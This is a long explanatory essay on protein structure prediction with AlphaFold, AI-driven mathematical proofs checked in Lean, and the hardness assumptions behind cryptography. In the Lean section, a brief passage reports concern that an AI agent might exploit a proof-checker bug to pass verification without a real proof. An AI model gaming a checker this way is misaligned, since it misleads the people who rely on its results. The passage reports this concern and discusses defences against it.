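Some proteins don't fold reliably by themselves. Chen and colleagues describe how larger ones can get stuck partway and need *chaperones*, helper proteins that free a badly folded chain and let it start again. This resembles a restart in a SAT solver, except that the chain keeps nothing like the solver's learned clauses. Other proteins have no fixed structure until they bind to a partner, and some switch between two structures in response to conditions in the cell.

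Prions, which cause Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, are misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the same protein misfold too. The misfolded copies stack into very stable fibres. A protein's normal structure can therefore survive for years even if a large number of copies would be more stable in another arrangement, as long as a high energy barrier separates the two.

Levinthal suspected that such barriers mattered in ordinary proteins too. He studied a mutant enzyme that could fold only below 37°C but, once folded, stayed intact up to 90°C. If its structure depended only on which state had the lowest free energy, the enzyme should have folded at any temperature where the folded form was stable. The slow step turned out to be the pairing of two chains, so the experiment didn't show that a single chain can be trapped outside its lowest-energy state.

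Alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme, is a clearer case. David Agard's laboratory showed in 1998 that its working structure has a higher free energy than the unfolded chain. Bacteria make the enzyme with an extra segment that helps it fold, and the enzyme then cuts this segment off. A high energy barrier keeps it from unfolding afterwards. Even a perfect algorithm for finding the state of lowest free energy would therefore give the wrong structure for this protein.

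## Predicting protein structure with AI

AlphaFold 2, a neural network that DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the coordinates of a protein's atoms from its amino-acid sequence, without searching for the state of lowest free energy. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In training, the measured structure counts as the right answer even for a protein like alpha-lytic protease, whose working shape isn't its most stable state.

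### Hints from related proteins

Before the network runs, a search program looks through large databases for sequences related to the input, such as the same protein in other species. It lines them up in a *multiple sequence alignment*, with matching amino acids in the same column.

If two columns change together, the amino acids in those positions may touch. Suppose one has a positive charge and its neighbour in the folded protein has a negative one. A mutation that makes the first negative puts two negative charges side by side, which weakens the structure. A second mutation that makes the neighbour positive repairs the damage. Over millions of years, most surviving versions of the protein end up with opposite charges in the two positions. Here is a tiny alignment that shows only the charges:

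| Species | Column 12 | Column 47 | Column 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | + |
| 2 | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | + |
| 4 | − | + | − |

*Mutual information* measures how much one column reveals about another:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of sequences with $a$ in the first column and $b$ in the second, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares in each column alone. Columns 12 and 47 always have opposite charges. Each of the two combinations has a share of 1/2, while independent columns would give 1/4, so $I$ is 1 bit. Columns 12 and 80 show all four combinations equally often, so $I$ is 0.

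Real alignments are harder to interpret. If position 12 touches 47 and 47 touches 80, columns 12 and 80 may vary together even though they are far apart in the folded protein. Closely related species also share many amino acids because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Earlier programs corrected for these effects with statistical models, then passed a list of likely contacts to a separate folding program. AlphaFold 2 instead takes the alignment itself as input and learns from known structures which patterns matter.

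### From alignment to atoms

The network works on two tables. One holds the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, which encodes how the two lie relative to each other. The Evoformer, a stack of 48 similar blocks, updates both tables repeatedly. When two columns of the alignment vary together, the network changes the entry for that pair of positions, and the pair entries influence which positions it compares next.

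Distances in a real object also have to be consistent. If position $i$ is 6 ångströms from $k$, and $k$ is 6 ångströms from $j$, then $i$ and $j$ can be at most 12 ångströms apart. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for $(i, j)$ using the entries for $(i, k)$ and $(k, j)$, for every $k$. A chain of $n$ amino acids has about $n^3$ such triples, so the computation grows roughly as $n^3$.

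The next part of the network treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point. In eight rounds, the network moves and turns them according to the pair table, then sets the angles of the side branches. The whole network then normally runs three more times, each time using its previous structure as an extra input, so that later passes can correct earlier mistakes.

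AlphaFold 2 also gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the prediction would match a measured structure. The true score is calculated from the distances between an amino acid and its neighbours within 15 Å. It is the average of the percentages of those distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The network learned to estimate this score from proteins with known structures.

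Only the optional last step calculates physical energy. In this step, a standard program shifts the atoms slightly to remove overlaps, which makes the structure more chemically plausible but hardly changes its accuracy.

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It uses much less computation on the alignment and replaces the Evoformer with the "pairformer", which works mainly on the pair table. A diffusion model then generates the structure. It starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps, so different starting positions can lead to different structures.

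### Why the lattice theorems don't apply

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from similar sequences and known structures, and it is not guaranteed to find the fold with the lowest energy. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the chain. If a program that fast could find the lowest-energy fold of every sequence in the HP model, P would equal NP. The artificial chains in the hardness proofs have no related sequences in any database, so AlphaFold would lack the data it relies on to predict their structure.

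Its success therefore consists of being accurate on the usual inputs. These are mostly natural proteins, which evolution has already selected for folding well.

Predicting a protein's final structure also leaves most questions about how it folds unanswered. A prediction doesn't include the order in which parts of the chain form, how long they take or where the chain gets stuck. The intermediate shapes inside AlphaFold 2 don't show this either, because the pieces of the chain all start at one point and can pass through one another. Biologists still need experiments, simulations or a theory such as the funnel model to learn why a protein needs a chaperone or how a prion misfolds.

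### How CASP measures accuracy

Since 1994, researchers have tested their structure prediction methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. Laboratories that are about to solve a protein's structure provide its sequence, researchers submit predicted models before the structure is public, and independent assessors compare the models with the solved structure.

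The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS. For each distance $d$, let $P_d$ be the largest percentage of amino acids that can lie within $d$ Å of their measured positions when one structure is laid over the other. Then

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

If 40% of the amino acids can lie within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and 96% within 8 Å, the score is 69. An entirely wrong fold can score around 20 by chance, and a score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right.

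AlphaFold 2 debuted at CASP14 in 2020. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of CASP16, reports that the median of the best scores for each target rose above 90 at CASP14. That is close to the accuracy of experimental measurements, which is probably why the best scores for single proteins hardly improved between 2022 and CASP16 in 2024. Predicted structures also helped an assessor suggest corrections to three experimentally measured structures.

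A *domain* is a part of a protein that folds independently into a compact structure. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors didn't miss the fold of any domain. The remaining errors were mostly in details and in large proteins. Of the 21 units whose best score was below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

### Complexes, RNA and drugs

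Many proteins work only when they attach to others, and predicting these complexes is harder than predicting single proteins. More than 30% of the complexes in CASP16 were highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult. A person's immune system develops a new antibody within weeks, so the antibody's amino acids have not had time to evolve together with those of the virus protein it binds.

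One group, Kozakov–Vajda, did much better on antibodies, with a success rate of over 60%. It used a traditional docking program, which tries many ways of placing two proteins against each other and scores them with a physical model. It then refined the candidates with versions of AlphaFold. Search may therefore help most where evolutionary data are missing, but there were only eight such targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the success came from docking.

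Deep learning did poorly on RNA, which cells use to carry genetic messages and for many other tasks. Its best results were no better than those of traditional methods, and both were bad when no related structure was known. Hummer, He and colleagues report in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* that no prediction of a previously unseen natural RNA structure scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely cause is a shortage of training data. In 2024 the Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures of RNA alone.

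AlphaFold 3 outperformed every participating group at placing drug-like molecules on proteins. Its median error was just over 1 Å, about the largest error chemists could tolerate when choosing which compound to make next. Most of these targets were well-studied proteins with similar compounds already in the archive. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were much worse. The best method's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.42 with the measured ranking, which means it put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the groups the measured structures didn't improve their rankings, so inaccurate structures weren't the main problem.

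For CASP17, the 2026 round, the organizers chose categories in which deep learning had "yet to deliver", including antibodies, RNA and proteins with few known relatives (CASP, 2026). A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several tasks, including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. Mao and Yang (2026) reported these results for the news agency Xinhua on November 30 in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, based on information from the centre. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their structures. The centre gave rankings but no accuracy scores, so the announcement isn't evidence that predictions of antibodies or other complexes have become reliable.

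### Where single-protein predictions weaken

AlphaFold 2 is less accurate when its alignment contains few related sequences. DeepMind found that accuracy fell substantially with fewer than about 30. *Analysis and evaluation of CASP16 protein monomer predictions*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, also found worse results for proteins with small alignments. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the effect as minor but note that the test included very few such proteins. AlphaFold 3 may depend less on the alignment. It beat an AlphaFold 2 server by more than ten points on seven targets, three of them viral proteins, which often have few known relatives.

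Protein language models offer another way to use evolutionary data. They learn to predict missing amino acids in millions of sequences, so information about protein families ends up in the network's weights. At least 18 of the 68 groups that described their methods at CASP16 used such models, but none relied on them alone. Callaway and Naddaf reported in May 2026, in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, that ESMFold2, a newer system of this type, had produced a huge public atlas of predicted structures. AlphaFold 3 still has an advantage on complexes. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) scores both systems on how well they fit proteins together, with 1 as a perfect score. On 18 complexes from CASP16, AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.51 and ESMFold2 averaged 0.45.

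Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from folding, but it barely changes the list of related sequences, so the prediction often stays almost the same. Yuan and colleagues say that current methods are insensitive to mutations and to cutting a piece off the chain. Most groups mispredicted the shape of one viral fragment, possibly because the fragment folds differently when separated from the rest of the protein.

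Predictions are also weak for proteins that switch between shapes. Of ten CASP16 targets with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate, and the archive already contained distantly related proteins in that shape. Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold can predict alternative shapes that its training data didn't contain.

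Some parts of proteins never settle into a single shape. CASP16 included one such part, a flexible link of six amino acids between two domains. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with an estimate of how often each occurs. None of the 35 submissions, which covered two versions of the link, came close to matching both sets of measurements, even though the link is tiny compared with proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts almost perfectly.

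### Coding agents without a folding network

AlphaFold's accuracy depends on databases and on a network trained for the task. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general AI agents do without such a network. Twelve coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic predicted the structures of CASP16 targets, both with and without access to databases of sequences and structures. The agents could write and run programs within a fixed time but couldn't use any other neural network.

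The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. The second score is only slightly above what a wrong fold can get by chance. When the databases contained a close relative with a known structure, the agents were nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 because they could use the relative as a template. When a template search found nothing, their average was less than half of AlphaFold 3's, even with the databases. AlphaFold 3 can predict a structure from much weaker evidence because it learned in training how sequence patterns relate to shapes. The time limit may also explain part of the gap.

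Zheng and colleagues also tested whether energy calculations could replace some of this stored knowledge. They took two attempts by the same agent at the same protein and chose the one that scored better with Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, or with a traditional *force field*, a formula for the energy of a set of atoms. Each method picked the more accurate attempt only slightly more often than chance.

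This is a serious problem for search, because an agent that can't tell which of two structures is better gains little from generating more of them. The poor result has two likely causes. A protein's energy is a small difference between large attractions and repulsions, so a small error in the formula can reverse the ranking of two structures. Also, if both structures are far from the native one, the slightly closer one needn't have lower energy, since even a funnel-shaped energy landscape is bumpy.

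AlphaFold 2's confidence score is much better at choosing among its structures. In a CASP16 test with about 8,000 structures per protein, the one with the highest confidence was typically only 0.02 less accurate, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best one available. For the best independent methods, the gap was about 0.05. AlphaFold 2 generated these structures, and they were mostly better than the agents' attempts, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

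The results don't prove that predicting structures from physics alone is impossible. The agents had limited time, and better energy formulas or longer simulations might work better. The version without databases also wasn't a test of pure physics, since the agents could still use whatever they had learned about proteins in training.

### Designing new proteins

A protein designer starts with a task, such as binding to a virus, and looks for a sequence that will perform it. This can be easier than prediction because the designer can discard a sequence that seems unlikely to fold and try another. A common method uses one network to generate a shape that fits the target and a second to propose sequences for that shape. A structure predictor then checks whether each sequence is likely to fold as planned, and a laboratory tests the most promising.

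General-purpose models can now do some of this work. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed signs of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs at once, though it would be poor for a structure predictor. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of 20 designs would bind, but actual chances vary by target.

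Anthropic had Claude run a larger design campaign with open-source specialist models and obtained reliable measurements for 1,320 of 1,440 designs. Claude's tightest binder reached half of its maximum binding at a concentration of 3.9 nanomolar. The winning entry from an earlier design competition, measured on the same plate, did so at 45 nanomolar, so Claude's protein bound about 12 times more tightly. Specialist models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates in OpenAI's tests, so neither result shows how well a general model can design proteins without them.

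## Searching for mathematical proofs

A computer can check a mathematical proof without the laboratory tests that a protein design needs. Finding a proof is much harder, and theorists have shown that no program can do it reliably for every statement. Nevertheless, in 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis.

### Unbounded and bounded proof search

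A formal system is a list of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to follow. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Turing first showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. If a program halts, a record of its run proves that it does. Therefore, provided the system proves nothing false, an algorithm that could decide whether any statement has a proof could also decide whether any program halts.

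A computer can still search for a proof by going through all strings of symbols in order of length, checking whether each one proves the statement, and stopping at the first that does. If the statement has no proof, the search never ends. No algorithm can compute an upper limit on the length of every provable statement's shortest proof, because the search could then stop at that limit and decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do. Some short statements must therefore have extraordinarily long shortest proofs.

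Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols is NP-complete if $n$ counts towards the size of the input. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because SAT reduces to it by turning each formula into the statement "some setting of the variables makes this formula true". If such a setting exists, writing it down and evaluating each clause gives a short proof. Otherwise the statement is false, and a system that proves nothing false has no proof of it.

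### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

The logician Kurt Gödel raised the bounded problem in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann in March 1956, 15 years before Cook's theorem. He defined $\varphi(n)$ as the number of steps a machine needs, on the worst statement, to decide whether a proof of length $n$ exists, and asked how fast $\varphi(n)$ must grow for the best possible machine.

Gödel pointed out that if the growth were close to $kn$ or $kn^2$, for some constant $k$, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms, despite Turing's theorem. The user would pick $n$ so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless. Von Neumann was seriously ill and died the following February, and nobody has found a reply.

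If a machine could decide in time polynomial in $n$ whether a statement has a proof of length $n$, then P would equal NP, so most theorists believe that no such machine exists. It would find proofs and also establish when no proof of that length exists. The AI systems of 2026 sometimes find a proof, but when they fail, a proof of that length may still exist.

### The results of 2026

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the company found the counterexample while evaluating the model before release.

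On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers by a newer model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

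Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give percentages for the 372 problems, from which the approximate numbers in this table follow.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 38 | 0.9% |
| No result released | 3,628 | 90.7% |

Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly searching for exceptions to conjectures. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computing cost \$100 to \$1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the total cost per problem with a result was about 11 times that.

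One result in the release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{24}$, these bounds are roughly $10^{21}$ and $10^{12}$.

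On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, without an accompanying paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### What a proof checker does

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, such a proof is an expression that combines axioms and earlier theorems. If $h$ is a proof of "if A, then B" and $a$ is a proof of A, then applying $h$ to $a$ gives a proof of B. A small program called the *kernel* checks that the parts fit together in this way at every step, regardless of why those steps were chosen.

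A computer can check even an enormous proof quickly. A person reading one line of Alpöge's code every five seconds, day and night, would need more than two and a half years to finish. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Checking some large proofs requires an unusually powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a formal mathematics blog post, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

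The kernel guarantees only that the code proves the statement written in it, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that claims $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n \ge 3$. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ makes this false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it.

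About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. Among 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38 for which the code didn't state the paper's main result. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture covers the general case, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise.

Some theorem statements are hard to check because they depend on long definitions. The company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have checked all of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false.

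The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement that experts had examined. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because a programmer can make the kernel accept a false theorem by adding an axiom that assumes it.

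The kernel could also contain a bug. Researchers found several in 2026 with the help of AI, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had just finished a formally verified checker, and it also accepted the Riemann proof.

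Papers without formal proofs are more vulnerable to ordinary mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

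### Why checking helps the search

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

A proof checker can identify a correct proof. Without one, someone would have to read 300 plausible manuscripts, of which about three would be right. The coding agents that predicted protein structures had no such checker.

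A checker can also help train the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by attempting millions of problems in Lean. Each proof Lean accepted became a training example, which made similar steps more likely in later attempts. The network suggests a few promising steps at a time, much as the policy network in a Go program does, so the search skips almost all possible strings of symbols.

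OpenAI has disclosed much less about its 2026 models. In an email quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributed the May result to long *chain-of-thought* reasoning. The model writes out its thinking as it works and can use this text as a kind of memory. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning on only ten problems. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that nobody outside the company knows how it trained the model, or whether Lean checked proofs during the search or only afterwards.

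Fast checking can't fully explain these successes, because every problem in NP has it, including random formulas near the satisfiability threshold, which solvers fail on at modest sizes. Mathematicians' problems also come with many related theorems and techniques, many of which a language model learns in training. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new result about sieves, a standard tool for studying primes. Proven results can also shorten later proofs, much as learned clauses help a SAT solver. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function paper.

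People may also direct the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the October results, most of which needed only one prompt.

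### The problems without a result

Nine in ten of the problems given to the model led to no released result, but they aren't necessarily intractable. Some may have no proof or disproof from the usual axioms, as Gödel and Paul Cohen showed for the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. For others, every proof may be too long to find. The rest may have proofs of manageable length that the model missed. The success rate doesn't show how many problems belong to each group.

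The Riemann hypothesis belonged to the last group. OpenAI's October release contained only a partial result, although the model had probably spent much more than the usual three hours on the problem. The full proof appeared six weeks later.

Success rates also depend heavily on which problems a company chooses and which model it uses. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI earlier announced a rate of 45%, presumably for a different set of problems. Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that when the company published ten results in August, it didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the number was about 500, which would make the rate about 2%.

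### Are the problems people pose unusually easy?

Statements about random strings show how different an arbitrary statement can be from a typical research problem. Suppose $x$ is a string of zeros and ones recording a million coin tosses. The statement "no program shorter than 900,000 bits prints $x$" is almost certainly true, since there are fewer than $2^{900{,}000}$ such programs and $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings.

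For nearly every string, no program shorter than 900,000 bits can print it. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that the usual axioms can't prove this for even one string, assuming they prove nothing false. If they could, a program could go through all possible proofs until it found one for some string, then print that string. That program would be far shorter than 900,000 bits, so the proved statement would be false.

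Mathematicians usually ask questions that connect with existing theory, rather than questions about individual random strings, so useful techniques are more likely to be available. Even when no algorithm can answer every question of some type, the ones people ask may be easy. Another paper in the October release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Yet anyone can check that $y^2 = x^3 - 2$ has the solution $x = 3$, $y = 5$.

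Lists of open problems are also biased the other way, toward harder problems, because they leave out the ones mathematicians solved quickly. So the 4,000 problems were probably much easier than arbitrary statements but harder than most of what mathematicians routinely prove.

A problem's fame seems to be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Leech and colleagues report that the October release solved 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked most important. That is at least 18% of those it attempted, about twice the rate for the whole set of open problems. Famous problems may have more useful theory around them because more people have worked on them.

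Even so, AI might have solved only those famous problems that happened to suit it. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, calls this a reasonable suspicion about the earlier results. He considers the Riemann hypothesis different because people had named it for decades as a test of dangerously advanced AI, before they could see which problems AI would solve. But it is still a single problem posed by people, and a model could learn from more than 160 years of related theory.

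## Cryptography, where problems are chosen to be hard

While mathematicians tend to choose problems that existing theory might help them solve, cryptographers look for problems that nobody can solve. They build ciphers on these problems so that reading a message without the key would require solving one. A codebreaker searches for weak spots, much as the programs that beat KataGo did, but the cipher's designer chooses which instances of the problem the codebreaker faces.

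Unlike a SAT solver, which is still useful if it fails on one formula in ten, a cipher is worthless if it fails on one message in ten. It therefore needs randomly generated instances to be hard almost every time, which NP-hardness doesn't guarantee.

### One-way functions

Cryptographers need problems that are *hard on average*, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm solves more than a negligible share of the instances the cipher draws. An NP-complete problem can fail this test badly, as the padded problem of Hemaspaandra and Williams does.

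A cipher also has to produce each hard instance together with its solution, because the intended reader must be able to unlock the message. Random formulas near the satisfiability threshold seem hard enough, but whoever draws one doesn't know its solution either. A *one-way function* meets both needs. It is a function $f$ that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time but can't reverse. For every randomised polynomial-time algorithm $A$ and every constant $c$,

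$$\Pr_{x \in \{0,1\}^n}\big[\, f(A(f(x))) = f(x) \,\big] < \frac{1}{n^c}$$

once $n$ is large enough. The user picks a random $x$ and computes $f(x)$, which gives a hard instance and its solution at the same time.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Multiplying two large primes is a leading candidate, and the widely used RSA system depends on it being hard to reverse. Finding a factor of a random whole number is usually easy, since about 77% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Products of two large primes of similar length are thought to be much harder to factor. They are rare among whole numbers, but a program can easily generate them.

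Such products also yield formulas that are hard for SAT solvers. An engineer can encode a multiplication circuit, fix its output to the product, and read the two primes off any solution. The circuit is orderly, like those behind many easy industrial formulas, but the formula is hard because of the number chosen for the output.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in, given what theorists have proved.

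| World | What is true there | Possible cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Almost none |
| Heuristica | NP-hard problems have hard instances, but finding them takes about as long as solving them | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Ciphers for people who already share a key, and digital signatures |
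| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Also private messages between strangers |

The exceptions to "almost none" include ciphers whose keys are as long as all the messages they protect. In *public-key encryption*, anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it, so strangers can communicate privately without meeting first. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) explains that whether truly secure cryptography is possible depends on which world we live in.

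The success of SAT solvers shows only that some distributions are easy. This does not establish Heuristica, in which every distribution that a program can sample efficiently is easy on average, including products of random primes.

In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) warned on November 28 that bank transactions and nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved P versus NP. The danger would come from a proof that P = NP that also gave a practical algorithm. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't make encryption safe, because it would rule out only Algorithmica, the hypothetical world in which P = NP.

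Five days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The result shows that circuits limited to addition and multiplication need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent. This is a worst-case limit on one kind of computation, so it doesn't make any cipher safe either.

Public-key encryption needs stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) calls these assumptions shaky and argues that AI might break them. If every known public-key system failed, the world would in practice resemble Minicrypt, the hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. People could still encrypt messages with keys exchanged in advance, for example by courier.

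### Why people trust factoring

Few theorists believe that factoring is NP-complete, because a computer can quickly check a proof of either answer to the question of whether a number $N$ has a factor between 2 and $k$. The factor itself proves a yes, and the full list of $N$'s prime factors proves a no, since a computer can quickly check that each one is prime and that their product is $N$.

Factoring is probably not NP-complete. If it were, anyone could translate an unsatisfiable formula into a factoring question with the answer "no", and the number's prime factors would be a short proof that the formula has no solution. Most theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of any kind, by resolution or otherwise.

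People trust factoring because mathematicians have worked on it for a long time without finding a fast method for ordinary computers. They have found faster ones, though. The best published method for large numbers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

$$e^{\,1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}$$

steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits but much more slowly than an exponential.

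Researchers measure factoring progress on a public list of challenge numbers. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896, 16 days after the previous record, RSA-260 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs working at once. The table scales this up with the formula above.

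| Size of number | Status | Rough cost with the same method |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | Factoring record, September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |
| 1,024 bits | Legacy keys | 900 GPU-years |
| 2,048 bits | Usual minimum for RSA today | 1 trillion GPU-years |

The estimates ignore memory and the formula's smaller terms, but no plausible correction would make it practical to factor a 2,048-bit key with this method, though a better method could. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, one in digital signatures and one that makes keys easier to factor. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

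### Reducing the worst case to the average case

For some problems, theorists can prove that random instances are as hard as the hardest ones. A simple example is the *discrete logarithm*, which many systems use to agree on a key. One instance is to find the exponent $x$ for which $2^x$ leaves remainder 7 when divided by 11. Suppose a program can solve only random instances. We pick a random exponent, say 4, and multiply 7 by $2^4$ to get 112, which leaves remainder 2. Given 2, the program returns the exponent 1, since $2 = 2^1$. So $x + 4$ equals 1, up to a multiple of 10, and $x = 7$.

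The random exponent turned our instance into a random one, so a program that solves 1% of the instances for this modulus could solve any of them after about 100 attempts on average. This means that either nearly all of the instances are hard or none are.

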